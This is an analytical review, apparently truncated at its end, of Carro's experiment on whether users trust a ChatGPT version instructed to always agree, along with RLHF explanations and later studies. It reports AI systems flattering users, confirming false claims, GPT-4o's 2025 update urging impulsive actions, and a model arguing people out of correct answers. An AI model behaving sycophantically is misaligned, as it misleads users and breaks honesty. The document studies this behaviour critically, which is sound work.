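# "Flattering to Deceive": María Victoria Carro's experiment on sycophantic AI answers and user trust

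## Sycophancy, trust and the question the study asked

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), by María Victoria Carro, reports an online experiment on whether people trust an AI model that agrees with whatever they say. Fifty people answered factual questions with the standard version of ChatGPT, and another fifty used a version that Carro had instructed to always agree with the user. People with the agreeable version relied on it less. Of these 50 people, 29 followed it on every question, compared with 47 of the 50 who used standard ChatGPT. The trust they reported in the agreeable version also fell.

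There were reasons to expect the opposite. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and there is evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, whether or not that is accurate or warranted. A model that agrees with a user who is right has given a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the model should have corrected the user or at least added a qualification.

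Sycophancy takes several forms, and Carro describes two from a 2023 post by Nina Panickssery. Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false claim on a question that has a checkable right answer, such as confirming that Nice is the capital of France. Opinion sycophancy means siding with the user on a matter of opinion, such as politics or morals. For example, a model might agree with one user that the government should never raise taxes, then agree with another that it should raise them. Carro finds opinion sycophancy less surprising, because the text that models learn from contains many opinions and the model has to choose among them.

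Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, describe a broader form, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, feelings or self-image, typically when the user asks for personal advice. Such questions may have no factual answer to look up. In their example, someone asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, answered that the person was not at fault and praised their intention to clean up. A human commenter answered that parks leave out bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. Social sycophancy can also involve disagreeing with the user. Cheng (2025) gives the case of a user who says they think they did something wrong. A model that replies that their actions make sense flatters the user by contradicting them.

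Carro tests only the factual form. This keeps the experiment simple, because each question has a right answer and an agreeable model can be plainly wrong. But the findings may not apply to taxes or to rubbish in trees. Carro's definition is slightly narrower than the one above because it requires the model to recognise that the claim is false. The experiment does not depend on this, since the agreeable version had instructions to agree regardless.

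### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the typical procedure. Crowd-workers read several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to score answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This process can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. If the workers pick agreeing answers a little more often than accuracy warrants, the preference model learns to give extra credit for agreement, and the last step trains the chatbot to agree more.

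If raters slightly favour sycophantic answers, a chatbot trained on their ratings can favour them strongly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using the standard idealised description of RLHF. In this description, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers.

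Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time before this training, and that raters prefer the endorsement to the correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning choices into scores, endorsements then score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of an endorsement rise by a factor of 1.5, and the model endorses the false belief 27% of the time. With β = 5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the model endorses it 65% of the time. This illustration assumes that all endorsements get the same score and all corrections get the same score.

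Where raters lean towards corrections, the same mechanism makes a model correct its users more. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a large minority on which training would reinforce an error.

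Carro starts from work by Sharma and colleagues, who studied the models of 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data that the AI company Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a human rater had preferred the answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised the probability.

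In their other, more direct test, they collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction (such as "I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing paragraph above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing paragraph scored higher 45% of the time.

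The 95% figure comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single short sentence, so length and effort may account for much of it. The 45% figure is more informative, although the agreeing side had an advantage there too, because the researchers had picked each agreeing paragraph as the best of 4,096 attempts. They did this to see how raters would handle very skilled flattery.

Human raters did somewhat better than that suggests. Five crowd-workers judged each pairing of an agreeing paragraph with an explained correction, for 1,330 judgments in all. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. The test therefore measures how well people can spot a persuasive falsehood they don't already believe, not whether they like to hear that they are right.

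RLHF is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contribute. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but not all.

Carro's summary of this work, that human judgments "frequently favor sycophantic responses", is stronger than the results support, and later data weaken it further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three sets of human preference data and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.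 The gap was often largest where the user was right, which is harmless, but some raters also rewarded unwarranted agreement in some settings. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it ran slightly the other way.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a public case from a few months after Carro's study. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that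 user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-based signal.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release checks tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that ChatGPT's default personality deeply affects how people experience and trust it. Yet the measures OpenAI names for such trials are thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which don't include asking people whether they trust the model.

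### Liking an answer, trusting its source, relying on it

Carro's study asked whether users trust a model that agrees with them, as they might if raters reward agreement. Carro thinks they don't, at least for factual questions, and calls the result a paradox. Shapira and colleagues, who study how a preference for agreement gets into models, cite Carro among others for the claim that systems which rarely challenge mistaken premises feel less trustworthy. Raters can reward agreement even if it makes users trust a model less, because preferring an answer, trusting its source and relying on it are different things.

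A preference is a choice between answers, made at one moment and often by someone with nothing at stake. A man may enjoy hearing a friend praise his business plan and still take the plan to an accountant. Trust is an attitude towards the source of the answers. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI that explains its outputs, follows John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the source's advice.

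People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but their reliance also depends on their workload, the risks of the task and their confidence in their own ability. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Researchers who measure only trust or only reliance may therefore wrongly assume that people will act on the trust they report in questionnaires, or that people who rely on a system trust it.

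*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes how the two can differ in either direction. People may rely on a system they do not trust much because they have to. They may also place high trust in a system that aligns with them, without properly assessing its advice. The second possibility is the main worry about sycophancy, and Carro's result suggests that it is not inevitable.

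Carro measured trust in two ways. Perceived trust is what participants report on a questionnaire. Demonstrated trust is inferred from behaviour, which in this study means consulting the model and giving its answer as one's own. Scharowski and colleagues would call demonstrated trust "reliance". Inferring trust from this behaviour is unreliable when the model is agreeable, because it repeats people's own guesses back to them. Someone who consults the model, disbelieves it and keeps their first guess gives the same final answer as someone who believes it, and Carro's measure counts both as trust.

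More trust in an AI does not always lead to a better outcome. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting an AI's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. By that standard, people who stop using a model that confirms their mistakes are relying on it appropriately.

### Where the study came from

The experiment was a small project by a single author, María Victoria Carro, affiliated with the University of Genoa and the University of Buenos Aires. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, supported the work, and Carro thanks the June 2024 cohort of its AI alignment course. Carro posted the paper on arXiv on 3 December 2024 and also posted a summary on the forum LessWrong.

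The idea seems to go back to the course as well. BlueDot Impact offered course participants a list of possible projects, apparently the one that Carro cites. One entry says that the public might prefer models that agree with their views, but that this is unclear. It suggests training a model to be more or less sycophantic and then asking people which chatbot they prefer, or which they think is more correct on political topics. Carro changed most of this. She used written instructions instead of extra training and factual questions instead of political ones. Each participant in her study used one chatbot instead of comparing two, and the outcome of interest was trust.

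## How the experiment was run and what it found

Carro recruited participants living in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia or Canada through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Most already had considerable experience with language models. Participants spent less than 30 minutes on the task, and each earned £1.50 for completing the form. The results cover a control group of 50, who used standard ChatGPT, and a treatment group of 50, who used the agreeable version.

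Carro rejected another 70 people, or 41% of the 170 who took part. Some had not followed the instructions. Others were in the treatment group and had received accurate answers from a model that was supposed to agree with them, which Carro treated as a malfunction. She does not say how many people she rejected for each reason or from each group. The second reason could apply only to the treatment group, so the two groups were screened differently, which complicates any comparison between them. Carro also does not say how she assigned people to the groups. She presents the design as a way to estimate the causal effect of sycophancy, but that requires groups that were alike at the start, which researchers usually get by assigning people at random.

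A rejection rate of 41% is high. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, recruited 1,500 people from the same website to test two trust questionnaires and dropped only 15. But their participants had an easier task, watching two short videos and filling in forms, while Carro's had to open a separate chatbot and question it in a prescribed way.

### A chatbot with instructions to agree

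Carro made the agreeable version with OpenAI's GPT editor. A "GPT" here is a customised copy of ChatGPT with its own instructions, which apply to every conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) says anyone can build one without writing code.

Carro's five-sentence instructions describe a chatbot that is "excessively agreeable" and affirms whatever the user states or believes, accurate or not. It must never correct the user. It should offer praise and support, avoid any hint of doubt, and keep up a positive, enthusiastic tone. The instructions therefore set both the model's position and its tone. Carro names this exaggerated sycophancy as the study's main limitation, because it makes it hard to tell whether people reacted to the tone or to the substance.

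Instructions of this kind do not remove what the model learned in training. A chatbot that can correctly date Napoleon's death can still do so after being told to agree with every guess, and it sometimes gives the accurate answer despite the instruction. This presumably explains the malfunctions.

Carro also told participants how to enter each question. The treatment group seem to have been told to ask the model to consider their own beliefs, because some participants later said they would use a language model again if the instructions left this out. If so, the two groups differed in what they typed as well as in which model they used. Carro did not tell the treatment group what their model was for, but the prompt may have given some of them a clue.

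Carro does not name the model behind either version or say when the experiment took place. The BlueDot Impact course behind the project ran from June to October 2024, according to Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), so the experiment probably took place in the second half of that year, when ChatGPT's main model was GPT-4o. If so, it can no longer be repeated exactly in ChatGPT, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o there in February 2026, although developers kept their access to the model at that point. OpenAI has also stopped people with personal accounts from creating new GPTs. But Carro prints the instructions in full, so other researchers can give them to a newer model.

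### One question from start to finish

The task had three parts, each built around one factual question. The questions covered subjects such as quantities, countries, animals and dates. Carro wanted them to be hard enough that help would be useful, but with a limited range of possible answers so that people who had no idea could still make a sensible guess. In her published example, participants had to name the month in which Napoleon Bonaparte died, which was May.

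For each question, participants wrote down their own answer, consulted the model they had been given, and then submitted a final answer, which could be the model's or their own. They were not allowed to search the web, look in books or ask anyone else. Half of each group saw the correct answer before moving on to the next question. Carro added this step to help separate distrust of false information from distrust of agreement itself.

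Participants had to consult the model on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the second and third. Carro had told them that they could keep using it if they found it trustworthy and useful. This instruction makes it easier to interpret their later choices as signs of trust, since she had more or less defined them that way. It may also have prompted people to question the model's trustworthiness when they otherwise wouldn't have.

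The example of Ana, a participant who thinks that Napoleon died in March, shows how the groups' experiences differed. (Ana and the replies she gets are invented.) In the control group, she enters the question and ChatGPT replies that he died on 5 May 1821. She can change her answer to May or keep March. If she is in the half that sees the correct answers, the form then shows her that ChatGPT was right, which gives her a good reason to consult it again for the second question.

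In the treatment group, Ana enters the same question along with her guess, and the chatbot congratulates her on her excellent memory and confirms that it was March. She may be pleased or find the praise odd, but either way she has learned nothing about Napoleon. If she then sees the correct answer, she knows that the chatbot enthusiastically confirmed a mistake. If she doesn't, she can judge the chatbot only by its manner and any doubts she already had about March.

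If Ana had guessed May, both chatbots would have confirmed it, and the agreeable one would have looked competent. A model that always agrees is right exactly as often as its user, so someone who picks a month at random still has a one in twelve chance of being right after consulting it. The number of participants who caught the model in an error therefore depended on how many guessed wrong, a figure Carro does not report.

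### How Carro measured trust

To measure demonstrated trust, Carro counted a participant as having used the model on a question only if they entered the question into the model as instructed and followed its output in their final answer. Otherwise, Carro recorded that the participant had "skipped" the model. This label is slightly misleading because it also covers people who consulted the model and then rejected its answer.

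The rule works well in the control group when Ana's first guess is wrong, because she has to change March to May if she believes ChatGPT. In the treatment group, keeping March counts as trust whether or not she believes the chatbot. Her decision to open ChatGPT on the second and third questions is more informative, because using it was optional.

Even that decision can have other causes. As Carro acknowledges, some people may have already known the answer, and someone who knows when Napoleon died doesn't need to ask the model. Others may have kept using the model because they thought the researcher expected it. Carro also points out that people on Prolific earn more by finishing quickly, which may have led some to rush, and skipping the model would have saved them time.

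Carro measured perceived trust with a questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context, which participants completed before and after the task. Seven of its eight statements are favourable, for instance that the tool works well, its outputs are very predictable, it works quickly, and one can count on it to be correct. The eighth, "I am wary of the LLM" (large language model), is unfavourable. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), so a higher number means less trust on the seven favourable statements and more trust on the eighth.

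Carro chose this questionnaire because its designers made it for AI, while more widely used ones come from research on other kinds of automation. The test by Scharowski and colleagues supports the choice. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that either performed well or failed, and the questionnaire scores clearly distinguished the two. Answers to the eight items were also consistent with the items measuring one thing.

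They also caution that a single trust score can't show whether a low rating comes from active distrust or from not knowing enough about the system to trust it. This applies to Carro's conclusion that users distrust sycophantic behaviour, because most of her questionnaire measures how much trust they had left. Only the item about wariness measures something like distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues also recommend reversing the score on that item before averaging all eight, so that every item points the same way. Carro's statistical tests compared people's average responses before and after the task, but she does not say whether she reversed the item. If she didn't, the tests understate the change. Suppose a participant's scores on the seven favourable items each rise by half a point and the score on the wariness item falls by half a point, all of which indicate less trust. The average moves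 by 0.5 if the wariness item is reversed, but by only 0.375 if it isn't.

Participants also answered a few open questions besides the questionnaire. Before the task, Carro asked how often they used language models, for what purposes, and how reliable they had found them over the past three months. Afterwards, she asked how helpful and reliable the chatbot had been, why they had stopped using it, if they had, and whether they would use ChatGPT again.

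### What people did

In the control group, 47 of 50 people followed their model on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the treatment group. Carro writes that the control group followed the model "94% of the time", against 58% for the treatment group. These percentages count only people who followed the model on every question, so they leave out the times when other participants followed it once or twice. The 29 consistent followers in the treatment group account for 87 of the group's 150 answers. The other 21 people each followed the model on at most two questions, which could add up to 42 more. The treatment group therefore followed the model on between 58% and 86% of questions, and the control group on between 94% and 98%. Measured this way, the gap could be much smaller than the 36 percentage points between the reported figures.

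Carro calls the difference in behaviour significant, although the only statistical tests she reports concern the questionnaire. The counts support her claim. If people in the two groups had been equally likely to follow their model throughout, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The size of the difference is much less certain, because with 50 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 51 percentage points. These calculations assume the two groups are comparable, so they cannot correct for any distortion that the exclusions introduced.

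Some weaknesses in the measure make the result more convincing. Participants who disbelieved the model but kept their first guess were counted as following it, so the figure of 29 probably overstates how many people in the treatment group trusted the model throughout. Haste alone is also a poor explanation for the gap, because the control group had the same reason to hurry and almost nobody in it skipped ChatGPT. At most, people in a hurry may have dropped the agreeable model sooner because it was wasting their time.

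In the experiment, blatant agreement reduced reliance on the chatbot, but more than half of the treatment group kept using it, even though it could give them no information they hadn't given it. To continue, they had to choose to enter two more questions.

### What people reported

The questionnaire results were consistent with participants' behaviour. After the task, the treatment group agreed less with all seven favourable statements and more with the statement that they were wary. The control group's answers shifted the opposite way on all eight items, indicating that their trust in language models had risen. Using ChatGPT for a few factual questions apparently improved their opinion of it, even though most participants already knew such tools well.

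The fall in the treatment group did not exceed one point on any item. That could be a substantial loss of trust or a trivial one, depending on how far ratings on this questionnaire usually move. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, where 5 was the most trusting score, the average rating was 3.55 for a video of a chatbot answering basic questions correctly and 1.73 for a video of a chatbot claiming that the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000. A drop of a full point would cover more than half the distance between those averages, and a drop of half a point would cover a little over a quarter.

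The treatment group's ratings also fell on qualities that the model had not obviously lost. After the task, participants agreed less than before that its outputs were predictable, although a chatbot that agrees with everything is very predictable. They also agreed less that it worked quickly, although agreeing takes no longer than correcting. Perhaps people who had come to dislike the model rated it lower on everything without considering each statement separately. Some may also have read "predictable" as closer to "dependable".

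The ratings from before and after the task may also refer to different things. Participants first filled in the questionnaire before using the experiment's chatbot, so they must have been rating language models in general, or the ones they knew. Afterwards they may have been rating the version they had just used. Part of the fall could then reflect the difference between ordinary ChatGPT and a strange variant of it, even if participants' opinion of ordinary ChatGPT hadn't changed.

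The answers about future use fit this interpretation. Most of the treatment group told Carro that they would keep using language models. Of the 50 people in the group, 19 (38%) said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or with instructions that did not ask the model to consider their beliefs. Another 10 (20%) said they would because of very good past experiences.

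Carro concludes that the 38% saw the agreement as abnormal and blamed the prompt or the customised version. They seem to have kept their confidence in language models in general. They could also name a better alternative to go back to, which people would find harder if the chatbot they used every day had gradually become more agreeable.

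## Did participants distrust the agreement or the wrong answers?

A model that confirms wrong guesses is both agreeable and wrong, so people could distrust it for either reason. Carro thinks the agreement caused the distrust. People who used the agreeable model trusted it less than people who used standard ChatGPT. This was true even of those who never saw the correct answers, so she argues that they can't simply have been reacting to mistakes they had discovered.

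The answer to this question depends largely on the reveal, in which half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Carro writes that the effect "persisted regardless" of whether participants could check the model's accuracy. The tests she reports don't support that claim very well, though a comparison she didn't make supports it better. The weakest part of the argument is the last step, which treats distrust among participants who didn't see the correct answers as evidence that they distrusted the agreement.

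### Less use or less trust

The gap in behaviour is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Carro didn't test this, but a chi-square test on her counts gives a value of about 17.8 and a p-value of about 0.00003. If both groups were equally likely to follow their model, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100,000.

It is less clear that the gap measures trust, because following the agreeable model just means keeping one's first guess. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, avoid this problem by measuring how often a person switches to the model's answer when the two first disagree. This "switch fraction" can't be calculated for Carro's treatment group, because its model never disagrees with the user.

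Skipping the model is ambiguous too. Ana, the invented participant who thought that Napoleon died in March, may notice that the chatbot only repeats her guess and stop asking because she finds it useless, which isn't quite the same as finding it untrustworthy. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

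The 70 exclusions are harder to deal with because they depended on what happened during the task, and one of the reasons for exclusion applied only to the treatment group. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates this way, by selecting on something the treatment could have affected.

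The exclusions could have distorted the result in either direction. Treated participants who found the chatbot ridiculous may have stopped following the instructions, in which case excluding them hid some of the distrust. Some people in the control group may have ignored ChatGPT and searched the web, in which case excluding them made that group look more trusting than it was. From the counts alone, we can't even rule out that the treatment group would have trusted its model more than the control group did. Suppose that 35 of the exclusions came from each group, that all 35 in the treatment group would have followed their model throughout, and that none of the 35 in the control group would have. Then 64 of 85 people in the treatment group would have followed their model throughout, compared with 47 of 85 in the control group.

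That pattern is very unlikely, and the true gap probably favours standard ChatGPT. But a breakdown of the exclusions by group and reason would have helped a lot. *Just the Facts* (2026), which reports experiments on AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, gives the number of dropouts in each condition. In one of its studies, eight of the 26 dropouts had received no message from the AI because of a technical failure, five in the main treatment and three in the control condition.

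### People who never saw the correct answers

Carro divided each group by whether participants saw the correct answers and tested the change in reported trust in each half. In the treatment group, the change was significant among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.2609). In the control group, trust rose significantly both among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0114) and among those who didn't (p = 0.0304). These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect persisted whether or not people saw the answers. The argument depends on the treated people who never saw them, and theirs was the only half in which reported trust did not change significantly.

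But these results don't prove that the reveal made a difference either. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes inferring a difference from one significant and one non-significant result as a very common mistake. Two groups can respond almost identically and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article about teaching statistics, illustrates this with two imaginary drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds and drug B adds 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only drug A's effect is statistically significant. These results don't show that drug A works better than drug B. The difference between them is 15 seconds, with a standard error of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²), so it could easily be noise.

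We can roughly apply the same check to Carro's two treatment subgroups. If each subgroup had 25 people and answers varied equally in both, her p-values imply a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference between the two changes in trust. The reveal may have deepened the loss of trust, but the evidence is weak.

A more useful comparison is between the treatment and control participants who never saw the answers. Reported trust rose in the control group, so treated participants whose trust stayed level still declined relative to that group. If trust fell in this treatment subgroup, as it did in the treatment group overall, the same rough method gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. This supports Carro's interpretation, but the calculation depends on the direction of change in this subgroup, which she doesn't report.

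The behavioural results are similar. Carro says that 16 people in the treatment group who never saw the answers followed the model on all three questions. Since 29 people in the whole treatment group did so, the other 13 must have seen the answers. With 25 people in each half, there is no clear difference between 16 and 13 (p is about 0.39), but groups this small could easily fail to reveal a sizeable effect of seeing the answers.

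Only three people in the control group failed to follow ChatGPT throughout, so at least 22 of the 25 who never saw the correct answers must have done so. Among people who weren't shown the answers, the gap between standard ChatGPT and the agreeable version was thus between 24 and 36 percentage points. The result is borderline at the bottom of that range (p is about 0.1 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples) and strong at the top (about 0.002). People probably did turn away from the agreeable model without being told that it was wrong, but Carro states this more firmly than a comparison of 25 people with 25 allows.

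### What participants blamed

Carro's most direct evidence about the cause of the distrust comes from written comments. Of the 16 people who followed the agreeable model throughout without seeing any correct answers, 15 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 explicitly blamed its tendency to agree with them. Only two people in that half of the treatment group said anything positive. One called the model reliable for the task, and the other wrote that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

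These comments undermine the behavioural measure, which counts all 16 people as having trusted the model. They are better evidence for Carro's main claim, because these participants noticed the agreement and held it against the model without a reveal prompting them. She doesn't give the same figures for the nine people in this half who stopped following the model or for those who saw the answers, and she doesn't explain how she sorted the comments.

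It is also unclear what the 12 people meant. The survey had asked how helpful and reliable ChatGPT was "in providing you with accurate information", so someone who replied that it just agreed with them may have been giving a reason to doubt its accuracy rather than objecting to agreement itself.

People can have good reason to doubt a chatbot's accuracy without seeing a correct answer. Suppose Ana answers a question by picking a month at random, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot agrees with everybody and a 95% chance that it is always accurate. An accurate chatbot would confirm a random guess one time in 12, while an agreeable one would confirm it every time. So if the chatbot confirms her guess, the odds that it is agreeable rise by a factor of 12, which takes the probability from 5% to about 39%. If it then confirms a second blind guess on a question with 12 possible answers,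 she should be about 88% sure that it agrees with everybody. Participants won't have done this calculation, but many people would find it odd to guess blindly and keep being told they were right.

Ana takes the chatbot's agreement as a clue that its answers are probably wrong. Another participant might dislike being agreed with even by a chatbot that was right. Carro meant to tell such reactions apart by revealing the correct answers, but both people would distrust the chatbot without the reveal. People can still suspect an error when they haven't seen the correct answers, though they can't confirm it.

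### Five differences at once

Makin and Orban de Xivry advise that a control condition should ideally differ from the treatment only in the thing under study. Carro's two groups differed in at least five ways. The agreeable model was less accurate, always agreed, and offered praise. Its users also seem to have typed a prompt asking it to consider their beliefs, and they used a customised GPT instead of the familiar product. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could have lowered trust.

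Carro concedes part of this, that tone is hard to separate from substance. She adds that sycophancy is most dangerous when it is too subtle to notice, and her model's sycophancy was noticeable. Most of her participants were also experienced users who knew how chatbots normally behave, so they were probably better than average at spotting a strange one. Someone who had never used ChatGPT might have taken the congratulations at face value.

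She also notes that crowd workers have a reason to hurry, and that less than 30 minutes may be too short for trust to form. The short time may matter less for losing trust than for building it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people relied heavily on an AI adviser from the start and cut back, within five short conversations, only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust the adviser more as it proved accurate.

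Two further groups would have made the cause much clearer. One would use a model that is wrong without agreeing. If Ana said Napoleon died in March, it would tell her in ChatGPT's ordinary tone that he died in August. If people stopped using this model as readily as the agreeable one, its errors would be enough to explain the result. If they kept using it, something about the agreement or the praise must have put people off. The fair measure would be whether people chose to consult the model again, since following this model's answers would mean changing their own.

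The other group would use a model that agrees without praise. It would tell Ana only that March is correct, with the same prompt and customised label. If trust recovered to the level of standard ChatGPT, the gushing tone was the problem. If trust stayed low, tone was not the main cause, but the effect of the agreement would still need to be separated from the effects of the errors it produces, the prompt and the label. Testing standard ChatGPT with the same label and prompt would be an easy way to control for the last two.

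Jones and colleagues come close to testing a group whose model is wrong without agreeing. They told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to argue for an assigned answer in a series of conversations about reasoning questions. One version always argued for the wrong answer but took the participant's side in only half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it tried to talk people out of a correct answer they felt very sure of. When people had seen the right answer after each conversation, this version succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a version that had been right until then. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues also tested directly whether feedback changed the effect of a good or bad record, and it clearly did.

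If Carro's participants had behaved in the same way, wrong answers alone would not have put off those who never saw the correct ones. This supports her view that something other than the wrong answers put participants off. But the tasks differ, because a model that argues at length for a wrong answer can talk people out of their doubts, and Carro's model did not have to argue.

Studies of agreement without praise support her conclusion less. Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. They varied how often the model matched the prediction most people made, from 40% to 100% of cases. When people had no information about the model's accuracy, those who had seen more agreement trusted it more and followed it more on later predictions. When another 466 people learned how accurate the model had been,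 its accuracy affected how much they relied on it, but the earlier agreement had no clear overall effect.

An earlier experiment with simulated human advisers had a similar result. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, and separately varied how accurate the advisers were and how often they agreed with participants. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy made no difference. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still raised trust a little.

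So agreement by itself doesn't generally make people suspicious, and it tends to increase their trust when they can't check the answers. Carro's study most likely had a different result because the advisers in these other experiments appeared to reach their own view. If a second person looks at the dots and sees what you saw, that is some evidence that you were right. Carro's participants apparently typed in their guess and the AI repeated it with compliments, so they had reason to discount the agreement and perhaps to dislike the praise as well. To separate those two reactions, an experiment has to vary praise and agreement independently, as *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) did.

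## Why later experiments reach different results

Since Carro's study, several larger experiments have tested agreeable chatbots on users. In some, people trusted the agreeable chatbot as much as the alternative, or more. The experiments differ in how the chatbot spoke, how much it agreed, what people asked it, what the researchers compared it with and how long people used it. A few varied one of these directly, which helps show which differences matter.

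### Tone

Sun and co-author Ting Wang separated two things that Carro's instructions had combined, the position a model takes (stance) and the tone in which it speaks (demeanor). They randomly assigned 224 people in the United States to discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots, for about six minutes on average. Every chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. It then either argued only for that view or kept presenting both sides, either with plenty of praise or in a neutral, professional tone.

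Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. When it gave praise, they rated it less authentic if it agreed with them than if it gave a balanced response (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7). When its tone was neutral, they rated it more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). One participant who had the neutral, agreeing chatbot noticed the agreement and attributed it to having made good points. Among those whose chatbot agreed and gave praise, 26 expressed scepticism about it, and one of them compared it to a "yes man".

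The effect on trust was indirect and small. The researchers estimated how much agreement changed authenticity and how much trust went with authenticity, then multiplied the two. Calculated this way, the effect of agreement on trust in the chatbot's competence was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale with praise than without it (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.37). The method assumes that seeming authentic makes people trust a chatbot. But participants rated both after the conversation, so trust could equally have affected how authentic they found the chatbot.

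Agreement and praise also increased trust in other ways. Agreement made people less irritated and defensive, which raised the same kind of trust by about 0.25 points. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which raised it by 0.16. The paper's abstract states that flattering agreement reduced trust, but these estimates make that uncertain. They imply that when the chatbot gave praise, agreeing instead of staying balanced lowered trust by only about 0.09 points through lost authenticity, less than the gain from lower irritation. The estimates come from separate models and can't simply be added up, but the overall effect of flattering agreement may well have been positive.

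The study covered one topic, and its neutral chatbots were also more formal. Participants also noticed little difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. The sycophancy of Carro's chatbot, which was instructed to be "excessively agreeable", was probably much easier to notice.

### Degree

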